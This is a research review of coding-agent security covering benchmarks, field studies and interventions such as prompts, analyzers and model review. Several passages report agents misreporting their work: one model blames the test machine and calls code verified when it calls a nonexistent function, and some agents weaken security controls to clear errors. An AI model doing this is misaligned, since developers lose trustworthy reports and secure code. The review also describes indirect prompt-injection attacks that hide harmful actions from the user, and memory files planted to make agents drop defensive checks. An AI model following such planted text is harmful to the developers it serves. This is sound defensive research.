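| Review of the agent's permission requests | 95.6 → 29.2 | 95.4 → 77.1 |
| Restricted network access | 57.1 → 0.8 | 90.9 → 66.4 |
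| Read-only mode | 8.3 → 0.8 | 69.8 → 35.8 |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1 → 50.0 | 99.2 → 97.7 |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7 → 1.3 | 94.6 → 99.8 |
| Filter for injected instructions (one harness) | 26.7 → 23.3 | 85.0 → 83.1 |

The rows use different tasks, so the table can't show which protection is best, but some protections reduce useful work much more than others. Restricting the network stopped nearly all the attacks in its tasks, but it also blocked legitimate downloads, which accounts for almost all of the lost work. Blocking particular dangerous commands improved the legitimate work, partly because some attacks had spoiled the agent's reports by inserting secret keys.

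In the first row, another language model reviewed the permission requests, so the 29.2% does not show how well a person would do as the reviewer. Results also varied widely around that average. With review, Qwen Code let no attacks succeed but passed only half of the checks on legitimate work. In Codex, 95.4% of the legitimate work succeeded, but so did 81.7% of the attacks. Because all six harnesses ran GLM-5.2, the results don't show how Codex or Claude Code would perform with its usual model.

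### Attackers who can try again

Both benchmarks used attacks that the researchers had prepared in advance, but a real attacker can try many versions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which made some of the models. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

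In the 15 coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded. Across all scenario types, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages look small because every unsuccessful draft counts as an attempt, but participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause, while a real attacker would often lack this information. This is a good reason to expect a single real attempt to succeed less often, but it doesn't limit the chance that someone eventually succeeds. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition. The models date from 2025, most ran without extended reasoning, and participants attacked them in prepared conversations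 instead of complete products such as Claude Code.

Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date, so a model that resists all of them may still be vulnerable to new ones. In *The Devil is in the Context*, none of the selected older attacks worked on a recent model without a defence, but new attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases.

### Memory files that discourage security checks

An agent loads standing instructions at the start of a session from project memory files, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for several other agents. Anyone who can edit such a file can influence later sessions without changing the developer's request.

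In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested whether an agent's memory files could make new code less secure. They chose 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, three for each of 12 types of weakness. In this benchmark, an agent fills in missing code in C and C++ projects. For each type of weakness, they wrote two memory files that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering. One was worded as a recommendation and the other as a demand, and neither mentioned security.

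Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task once without a file and once with each version. Code counted as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input that had crashed the original software. In every condition, between 80% and 92% of the solutions passed the developers' functional tests, which were run separately.

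The malicious files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. The largest change was three tasks, and the researchers calculate that any change of fewer than six could be due to chance. These results therefore can't establish their conclusion that the files affected the code's security.

Comparing the same tasks with and without a file is more informative. In 30 of 204 such pairs, only one solution was secure. It was the one without the file in 15 pairs and the one with the file in the other 15. The average effect across all configurations is therefore zero, with a margin of error of about 5 points if the pairs are independent. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because each solution without a file appears in two pairs.

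A large average effect is therefore unlikely for these files and agents, but a small average effect or a larger effect on a single agent is possible. Written advice to omit checks seems to have had much less influence than the insecure neighbouring code did in the Zurich experiment, although the two experiments used different models and tasks. The memory study also had no harmless file for comparison. Its planted file was the only instruction file in the repository, which probably made it more prominent than it would be in a real project.

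The agents differed more in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out checks because an instruction in the file said to, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. With either model, OpenCode rarely mentioned the file in its final message, though it often did in its reasoning, which a developer may never read.

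In 18 sessions, the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but recognizing the attack did not reliably protect the code. In three of those sessions, the agent did not produce a secure solution, although it had done so on the same task without a file. The reverse happened in two. The agent named the file in its final message in only four of the 18 sessions.

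## Comparing test results with code in real projects

A company that compares benchmark scores usually wants to know how secure its own software will be. Four field studies partly address this by examining code that people actually requested, but none checks whether agents with higher benchmark scores leave fewer vulnerabilities in finished software.

Two of the studies use pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked at which security-related changes by agents the maintainers accepted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed agents' changes for 90 days after merging. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) searched for vulnerabilities in applications that AI had written almost entirely. *WildCode Revisited*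 (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) analyzed code from conversations with ChatGPT.

| Study | Code examined | How the researchers identified AI's work | Human comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiq and colleagues | 1,293 security-related pull requests by five agents | Agents' accounts, labels and records of changes | 634 security-related pull requests |
| Kraishan | 33,596 pull requests by the same five agents | The same dataset and labels | 4,027 pull requests |
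| Deng and colleagues | 200 web applications in public use | Traces of Claude Code or Lovable, and AI labels on at least 90% of the changes and lines | None |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 82,843 conversations containing code | Conversation logs | None |

### From generated code to a real attack

Benchmark requests are often riskier than everyday ones, and benchmarks leave out what happens to the code afterwards. In a real project, a developer may change or reject the code, and automatic checks may block it. Later work can remove a flaw or add one.

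*Between the Commits* (2026) points out that studies of finished projects can't detect errors that somebody fixed before committing the code (recording it in the project's history).

Attackers also have to reach the code to exploit a flaw in it. Only 984 (11%) of the 8,695 web applications that Deng and colleagues collected were running at a public address, so a flaw in one of the others may never harm anyone.

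### Do developers notice insecure code?

Early experiments tested people working with an assistant. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes one by Perry and colleagues, in which participants completed five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked more on their prompts wrote more secure code. Sandoval and colleagues ran another user study, and Kraishan describes the two studies' conclusions as partly conflicting.

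Newer research examines code review more closely, which matters more when an agent writes the whole change. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them work with AI assistants. The engineers tended to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it.

That makes security depend on developers reviewing the code, which they find difficult. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers had trouble reviewing unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. In the import service example, a developer who relied on the tests would have approved the vulnerable code. The same paper cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so the approval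 setting alone is weak evidence of how closely someone is watching.

Developers who distrust the tool don't necessarily review its code well either. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* also describes a study in which developers distrusted the security of AI-generated code but rarely found problems in it. According to the summary, they may have overestimated their ability to spot flaws, though the code may also have had few flaws.

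### What maintainers accept

Siddiq and colleagues measured what maintainers did with agents' code. They used part of AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. That part covers 2,807 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars each. A keyword search found 2,598 possible security pull requests, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 1,293 were mainly about security. These made up 3.8% of the agents' pull requests.

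Maintainers merged 61.5% of the agents' closed security-related pull requests, compared with 79.2% of those by human developers. Siddiq and colleagues take this as evidence that reviewers are especially cautious about security changes from agents.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human pull requests came from 198 of the 520 projects that the agents' came from. The researchers also did not adjust it for the size of the pull requests, although doing so made a large difference in another of their comparisons. Among the agents' pull requests, the merge rate was 15.8 percentage points lower for security-related ones than for the rest. When the researchers grouped them by the length of their descriptions, a rough measure of size, that gap disappeared for short and medium ones and shrank to 6.8 points for long ones.

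The time to a decision doesn't suggest unusually strict review either. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for agents' security-related pull requests, 7.0 hours for humans' security-related pull requests, and less than seven minutes for agents' other pull requests. Seven minutes is too short to examine a large change for vulnerabilities, although some developers may have read the code before the agent submitted it.

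Acceptance also doesn't show that a change is secure, even when the change is meant to improve security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep on 675 AI-generated pull requests of this kind and got 853 warnings about newly introduced weaknesses. The most common weakness was a text-matching pattern that can take extremely long to process certain inputs. Semgrep's warnings were often wrong in other studies, so the number of real vulnerabilities was probably much lower.

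### What happens after merging

Kraishan started with the same 33,596 agent pull requests, so the two studies are not independent. The human group came from 810 projects where agents had also worked, during the same period (December 2024 to July 2025).

Kraishan searched the added lines in 8,933 pull requests for text patterns associated with eight types of security weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception among the agents, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were also much larger. Overall, the agents were less likely than humans to write a password or key directly into the code or to use functions that run text as code.

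A text search misses flaws that depend on context, such as a missing permission check, so the result shows only that agents made fewer of some easily recognizable mistakes.

Kraishan also looked for reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, within 90 days of merging.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Median lines changed, all pull requests | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 63 | 6.1% |
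| Claude Code | 267 | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 96 | 11.4% |
| Human developers | 3,035 | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from the human developers by more than chance could easily explain. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Codex's low revert rate may be due more to where people used it than to Codex itself. Codex had 17,756 merged pull requests, but all five agents together submitted only 9,750 to the 810 shared projects, so at least 8,000 of Codex's went to other projects. Siddiq and colleagues report that one project accounts for 8,913 of the agents' pull requests in the dataset. If Codex submitted most of those, its revert rate may largely reflect how that project works.

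Reverts are also an imprecise measure. Kraishan looked for later changes that touched the pull request's most-edited file and mentioned a revert in their description. Such a change might have undone somebody else's work on the same file, and the search missed flawed code that developers rewrote instead of reverting. Ninety days is also a short time for security problems to surface, because a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. The study is stronger evidence that agents' code did not create a lot of extra maintenance than that the code was secure.

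### Applications written almost entirely by AI

Deng and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities directly. They studied "vibe coding", in which a user describes an application in ordinary language and leaves most of the design and programming to AI. They found 74,800 repositories with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept the 9,041 in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines carried AI labels. Of these, 984 were web applications in public use, and they picked 200 of those at random.

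Two AI agents, each with two sets of auditing instructions, examined every application. One agent was GitHub Copilot, which is owned by Microsoft, Fan's employer. The audits produced 11,150 reports. After merging the many duplicates and checking that AI had introduced each flaw, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent tested whether an attacker could exploit them, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of those and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities.

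Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The most common problem, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which lets people see or change things without permission.

The audit seems to have been thorough. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the repositories without seeing the results and found nothing the audit had missed. The audit also detected 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application.

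The 91% counts an application as vulnerable if any part of it has a flaw, so it isn't comparable to a benchmark's failure rate. The median application in the full collection had more than 8,000 lines of code, while the missing features in SusVibes average 172 lines. There was also no human comparison group, so the figure doesn't show whether people with the same skills and time would have done better. Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, including a rate of 3.7% for broken access control. But they warn against a direct comparison because the applications and the methods of finding flaws were very different.

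The causes of the vulnerabilities are more useful for judging whether benchmarks test the right things. The researchers traced 658 of the vulnerabilities (55%) to security requirements that the user had not stated, such as checking permissions on the server. In LSCBench, agents also tended to leave out what the specification did not mention.

Another 260 vulnerabilities (22%) arose in ways that a test with a single request would mostly miss. In 110 cases, the agent protected one part of an application but not others that needed the same protection. One application required a key for its new functions but not for 11 older ones. In 100 cases, the agent removed an error by weakening a security control, and in 50 it never returned to a task it had postponed. One login page accepted users without checking their passwords because the check was still on a to-do list.

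### Code from ordinary conversations

Khanmohammadi and colleagues could see who wrote the code, rather than having to infer it, because they used conversations from WildChat. This public collection covers April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They checked the code with OpenGrep, a static analyzer, and reviewed some of the results by hand.

The rate of flagged code varied greatly with the task. Of 264 conversations with code for hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, 54 (20%) triggered a warning, mostly about outdated methods. Of 970 conversations with database commands, 61 contained a possible SQL injection (6.3%, although the study reports 3.9%). About 15% of the conversations with C or C++ code used functions that can easily cause memory errors. In Java, the researchers inspected 30 cases of deserialization and considered all of them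 vulnerable. One involved the same SnakeYAML mistake as Kimi K3's import service.

Context could change the result considerably. Predictable random numbers are dangerous in a password generator but harmless in most games. The researchers checked 3,032 conversations, reviewed the suspicious cases by hand, and found only 17 in which predictable random numbers created a security problem.

Most of these rates are well below the 40% rate in Pearce and colleagues' deliberately risky scenarios, though flaws that OpenGrep missed could explain part of the difference. The models are now old, and the logs don't record whether anyone used the code.

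Because users wrote their own requests, the conversations show behavior that a benchmark with prepared requests would not have revealed. Users rarely asked about security, and in 84 conversations they pasted in real passwords or access keys.

### Why counts of AI-related CVEs depend on detection

Another approach is to check whether AI wrote the code behind reported vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar does this for public security advisories (vulnerability notices, including CVEs). In April 2026, Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reported 74 confirmed cases among more than 43,000 advisories.

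Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes a system that starts with a vulnerability's fix and searches the project's history for the commit that introduced the flaw. It then looks for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address. If it finds one, it uses a language model to assess whether that commit caused the vulnerability.

This works only if the advisory has a public fix and the commit still carries a label. By 24 March, the project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, listed 78 cases from 46,831 advisories. Roughly 11,200 of the advisories (24%) had a fix, so the 78 cases are 0.2% of all advisories and 0.7% of those with a fix. Neither percentage is AI's share of vulnerabilities, because AI may also have written code that carries no label.

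Hanqing Zhao, one of the project's researchers, also called the 74 cases a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao cited OpenClaw, a program that has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. The team could confirm only about 20 of those cases because most of the AI labels are gone. Counting all 300 would raise the total to more than 350.

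Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. AI-generated code may have become less secure, but developers may also have used more of it, labelled it more often or found more of its flaws. The counts also don't show which tools produce the least secure code. Georgia Tech says that Claude Code and Copilot account for most cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

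An AI label linked to a vulnerability may refer to the fix rather than the flawed code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found signs of AI use connected with the fixes for 469 advisories, but this is not evidence of who wrote the original flaws.

Unlabelled AI code affects nearly all research on public code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which covers 6,699 repositories, could identify AI's work only where a tool had left explicit traces. *LLMVul* (2026) treats labels that a tool adds automatically as stronger evidence than a developer's remark that AI helped. It also cites an estimate that about 2% of commits in production repositories show signs of AI, while more than 80% of the developers in Stack Overflow's survey used AI tools. The human groups in the two pull-request studies may therefore contain a lot of unlabelled AI code, which would make people and agents look more alike than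 they are.

### What field data can check, and what a benchmark can

Deng and colleagues also turned some of their field results into a controlled test. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and had GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, build the same function three times. The same or a similar flaw appeared in 54 of the 210 runs (25.7%). The researchers had chosen tasks on which an agent had already failed, so even an equally good model could be expected to fail less often on a second try.

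The researchers could learn things from the controlled test that they could not learn from the finished applications. With the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, the flaw appeared in 55 of 210 runs, so a better model alone did not help. The researchers tried eight configurations, and in 22% of the combinations of task and configuration, the three identical runs did not all give the same result. In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw across all configurations, the agent explicitly recognized the risk but still left the code insecure.

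Field data can't isolate causes the way a benchmark can, because developers choose different agents for different work. The pull-request studies also compare agents by product name instead of by configuration. A benchmark can hold the configuration constant, repeat the same task and test a new model before anyone relies on it.

Data from real projects can show what a benchmark can't, including how often developers make risky requests, which flaws they catch in review, and how many vulnerable applications end up on the public internet. It can also show whether a benchmark leaves out common failures, such as protecting a new function but not the existing ones.

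## Using results to change prompts, tools and review

A low security score shows that a coding agent needs work but not what to change. To decide that, its makers have to find a recurring mistake and work out which part of the tool might prevent it. They can change the instructions, the harness's checks or the code review process without changing the model. They can then repeat the same test, keeping everything else the same, to see whether the change helped.

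Different mistakes call for different changes. In the 120 failed LSCBench attempts that security experts reviewed, Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 tended to allow anything the specification left unclear. Qwen3.8-Max more often wrote code that froze or ran extremely slowly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often attributed its own errors to the test machine. A reminder about security would not have fixed its mistake in the import service task, where its build failed for lack of a network connection, as Kimi K3's had. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reread the file and reported it as verified instead of finding another way to compile it, although the code called a function that doesn't exist.

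### One full round of improvement

*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole cycle for a model's standing instructions. For each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous types of weakness, a language model wrote harmless Python tasks that didn't mention security flaws. The researchers ran the model under test on these tasks and kept 20 per type where Semgrep flagged the resulting code. They used half of the kept tasks to improve the instructions and saved the other half for the final test.

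They then expanded the first half by rewording. Starting from a task x, a language model writes a new version x′. The system runs each version repeatedly to estimate p, the chance that Semgrep flags the answer, and replaces the old version with this probability:

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)$$

A version that fails more often always replaces the old one, and a version that fails half as often replaces it half the time. Each rewording starts from the last accepted version, so the tasks become more varied but remain risky.

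GPT-5.4 then rewrote the instructions using the model's answers, the flagged lines and the types of weakness. The system kept the most successful versions and repeated the process. On the tasks saved for the final test, the best instructions reduced the share of flagged answers by up to 48%, depending on the model, while about as many answers as before passed the functional tests. The instructions also helped on 203 tasks that were not used to write them, taken from real sessions with coding agents.

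Code injection and missing authentication were exceptions to the general improvement. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file can't capture. They also warn that instructions written for one model may not suit another. More seriously, Semgrep was used to select the tasks, guide the rewriting and grade the results, so some of the improvement may come from code that merely avoids Semgrep's patterns.

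### Security reminders across generations

Adding a security reminder is a much easier change, but it helped little with older models. Pearce and colleagues saw no benefit with Copilot in 2021. In *Broken by Default* (2026), which tested five models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 50 requests, security instructions reduced the average share of vulnerable answers only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Flaws in memory allocation hardly changed. *CodeAssay* (2026) found no consistent drop in analyzer warnings across seven models. Bandit's warnings fell from 24 to 15 for GPT-4o, but its low-severity warnings rose from none to 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

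Reminders could also make code less likely to work. In *SecPI* (2026), security instructions lowered the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 by 4.1% and 6.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that doesn't test security. But *CodeAssay* found no significant loss of correctness for any of the models it tested.

Zhao and colleagues tried more specific advice on SusVibes, using SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In one version, the agent first chose the types of weakness it thought relevant from a list. In another, the researchers named the type that the task would test. In the original 2025 study, such measures cost about seven points of functional success and did not raise the joint pass rate. The researchers later revised the benchmark, leaving 186 tasks, and reported these results, in percent:

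| Instructions | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0 | 11.8 |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0 | 14.5 |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4 | 15.1 |

The joint pass rate now rises by only five or six solutions, which could be chance. Even naming the exact weakness, which few users could do, made little difference. When the agent chose the weakness types itself, it listed about seven per task. It still missed a third of the relevant types in tasks it went on to solve securely, and 44% in tasks where its code worked but was vulnerable.

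A one-sentence reminder has had a much larger effect on newer models. The table gives the full results of Wu and colleagues' LSCBench rerun, as percentages without → with the reminder.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 | 27.7 → 52.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 | 24.5 → 43.6 |
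| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 | 24.6 → 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 | 24.5 → 27.1 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint pass rate rose by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Without the reminder, the four models' working solutions were almost equally likely to be secure, but with it, GPT-5.6-Sol's were about twice as likely to be secure as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A test with only neutral requests would not have shown this difference.

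The two benchmarks contradict each other less than they seem to. Every SusVibes run already included a general reminder, so Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of further advice, while Wu and colleagues compared a reminder with no reminder. The benchmarks also used different tasks and harnesses.

Still, the models' abilities probably matter. The LSCBench reminder named no weakness or remedy, so the models that improved could probably already avoid many of the flaws they had been leaving in. Models that reason before answering may benefit more. Andročec (2026) points out in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* that a general reminder helped such models on BaxBench but not other models.

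*SecureVibe* (2026), a study of how to train more secure agents, found that among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, those that passed the security tests were more likely to include a plan for the relevant risk, code to protect against it and a test of that protection. The correlation with passing was 0.29 for planning, 0.47 for coding and 0.20 for testing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of the gain from a reminder could come from the model taking these steps more often, but the study did not test this. That explanation would also fit DeepSeek-V4-Pro's small improvement, since a model can try to protect its code without doing so correctly, and the experts who reviewed its failures found checks that provided no real protection.

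The reminder hardly helped with some weaknesses, even in the three models that improved. Their joint pass rates reached about 50% for deserialization, file paths and memory safety, but stayed very low for information exposure and server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server fetch an address or file they choose, as in the LocalAI task. A general request for security doesn't specify which files a remote user may read.

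### Longer lists of requirements

A user can also state exactly which protections the code needs. Andročec wrote 100 specifications for web applications and had Claude Code and Codex each build every application twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. The paragraph called for measures such as strong password hashing, secure session cookies and access control. Several scanners then examined all 400 applications.

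With the paragraph, the scanners reported 35% fewer findings per application, give or take about five points, and the effect was similar in both tools. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell by nearly half. But the applications declared about twice as many outside packages, which increased the number of serious known vulnerabilities in those packages. The agents often added login and session features to applications that had no users, because the requirements mentioned those features. The median build time rose from 180 to 350 seconds in Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds in Codex.

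Andročec did not confirm that attackers could exploit any of the findings, so vulnerabilities may not have fallen by a third as the findings did. The growth in packages is more certain because it comes from counting the packages each application declares. A test of a single function would miss this side effect.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used BaxBench tasks to test whether code was both functional and secure. When a model received specific security requirements and wrote the code in a single response, 86% of its working solutions withstood every attack, compared with 65% without the requirements. The improvement looks smaller when these percentages are converted into numbers of solutions.

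| Setting | Working, without → with requirements | Working and secure, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 26 → 21 | 17 → 18 |
| Agent using FastAPI | 23 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| Agent using Flask | 24 → 19 | 18 → 16 |

FastAPI and Flask are Python web frameworks. In all three settings, the secure share rose almost entirely because five fewer solutions worked. The number of secure, working solutions barely changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With requirements, more applications rejected the input that an attack needed, so the evaluators could not assess them. Someone who reported only the secure share would have recommended a change that did not give users more usable code.

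### Interrupting the model after a warning

Instead of describing every risk in advance, the harness can wait until the model writes something suspicious. Lunghi and colleagues tested this with a method they call Steering:

1. Each time the model finishes a line, the harness runs Semgrep, provided that the code so far is valid Python.
2. If Semgrep raises a warning, the harness stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
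3. The harness adds the warning to the user's request, with advice on how to avoid the problem. GPT-5.2 wrote this advice for each rule before the experiment. The model should follow it only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
4. The model continues from the remaining code. If the same warning appears in the next round, the harness deletes everything and the model starts again, since the cause may be an early decision such as which package to import.

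The harness interrupts a program at most five times. If the warning persists, the model completes the code without further checks.

In a second method, called Comment, the model describes each block of code in a short comment before writing it. After a warning, the harness goes back to the last of these comments and inserts another that names the problem to avoid.

The researchers compared these methods with approaches that repair finished programs. In FDSP, the model reads Bandit's report, proposes several fixes and tries each one, for up to five rounds. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and revises its own code without an analyzer. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the benchmark best suited to analyzers. The first three columns are percentages, and the last two show cost relative to ordinary generation.

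| Method | Working | Secure | Both | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Comment | 81.3 | 60.3 | 45.7 | 1.9× | 5.4× |
| Steering | 82.2 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 1.7× | 9.6× |
| FDSP | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 9.8× | 8.0× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 18.3× | 18.0× |

Steering raised the share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%, almost as much as FDSP, with less than a fifth of the tokens. It was not faster than FDSP, because running Semgrep after every line takes time and this model normally answers within seconds. Self-Refine did nearly as well without an analyzer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model another chance to improve its code. The study did not test a simple security reminder, which might have achieved some of the same gain with almost no extra tokens.

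The two older Qwen2.5 models did not benefit significantly on any of the three benchmarks, possibly because they struggled with fixes that required restructuring a program. Removing `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, usually requires this. After warnings about `eval`, steering turned 21 of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's 33 affected programs from insecure into working, secure ones and broke none. For the larger Qwen model, it fixed two of 63 and broke 23. Replacing an unsafe XML parser is easier because a safer one can take its place directly. After warnings about the parser, steering fixed nine of the larger Qwen model's 99 affected programs and broke six.

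False alarms did the most damage on BaxBench, where Semgrep warns against a network setting that every specification requires. The models received this warning in 83 cases where the original program worked. In 79 of them, they removed the setting despite the instruction to put the task first, which made the server unreachable. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Steering reduced the share of applications that attacks broke into from 32.1% to 22.2%, but largely because more applications stopped working. The share that was both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

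The models followed some warnings less readily. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches an address supplied by the user. Semgrep flags this feature too, but DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept it about half the time. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that a harness should filter out warnings that contradict the task before the model receives them, because telling the model to ignore them is not reliable enough.

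### Why the guide can't be the only judge

An evaluator relying on the analyzers would have reached a much more favorable conclusion. The 12 RiskyPy comparisons covered four analyzer-guided methods and three models. Across them, the share of working programs without warnings rose by 12 to 48 percentage points, but the independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

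In one case the two measures moved in opposite directions. When the smaller Qwen model used a version of FDSP guided by Semgrep, the share of working programs without warnings rose from 17.8% to 46.6%. The share that was working and secure according to the independent judge fell from 31.5% to 27.4%, although that drop could be due to chance.

The independent judge makes mistakes too, but it was not used to choose the corrections. SecureForge has no comparable check, so its 48% reduction in flagged answers is weaker evidence than the two much smaller gains that the judge confirmed.

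### Having another model review the code

Wu and colleagues suggest that a second model might notice what the first one missed, because their six models together secured 44.0% of the 450 tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol together secured 162 tasks (36.0%).

These figures show potential coverage, because nobody reviewed any code. The 44.0% assumes that someone always picks a secure solution when one exists, which the researchers could do only because they already had the test results. Picking one of the six models' solutions at random for each task would give about 21% working and secure, less than the best model achieves alone.

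The 44.0% figure is also not an upper limit for review. A model may recognize a flaw in finished code even if it would have made the same mistake when writing it, so a reviewer might help with some of the 252 tasks that no model secured. Finding out requires testing how well models review code.

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) report such a test at Airbnb, where both work. They collected vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired testers and company engineers had found in Airbnb's software. An agent reviewed 40 pull requests that had each introduced a known vulnerability and, separately, searched 49 versions of the company's code, each from just before a vulnerability was fixed. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri let the agent read and search files but did not tell it what they were looking for. GPT-5.5 then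 judged whether acting on the agent's findings would have largely removed the known problem.

The researchers also tried to improve the agent's instructions. They gave GPT-5.5 the records of missed cases and the vulnerability descriptions, had it revise the instructions once, and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of known vulnerabilities found before and after the revision, separated by an arrow.

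| Reviewing model | Pull requests | Existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 → 57.5 | 61.2 → 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 71.4 → 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5 → 17.5 | 36.7 → 44.9 |

The revision produced no confirmed gain, since no result changed by more than four cases. This is disappointing because the same cases were used for both the revision and the retest, which should have made improvement easier. SecureForge avoided this reuse by setting aside separate tasks for the final test.

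The agent also had different instructions for the two kinds of review. In pull requests, it was to report only newly introduced problems and omit doubtful ones, while in existing code it had to search much more widely. All three models found more in existing code, but the study can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the different cases. In 12 of the 40 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no problems. Many of these were small changes, such as one altered setting.

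Choosing a reviewer by its overall score can be risky. GPT-5.5 found the most vulnerabilities in pull requests, but in three cases it read a file that used SnakeYAML's default parser and did not report the problem. Kimi K3's import service was vulnerable because it used this parser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably caught the mistake. In another case, both models noticed code that bypassed a permission check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described it as an unusual style of programming, while GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could use it to act on another user's behalf.

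Adding a second reviewer would not help with the problems that all three models consistently missed. These included errors in business rules, known vulnerabilities in outside packages, confidential fields in a program's responses, and attacks that pass through several services. Some depend on company knowledge that the code doesn't contain, much like the information exposure that reminders failed to prevent in LSCBench.

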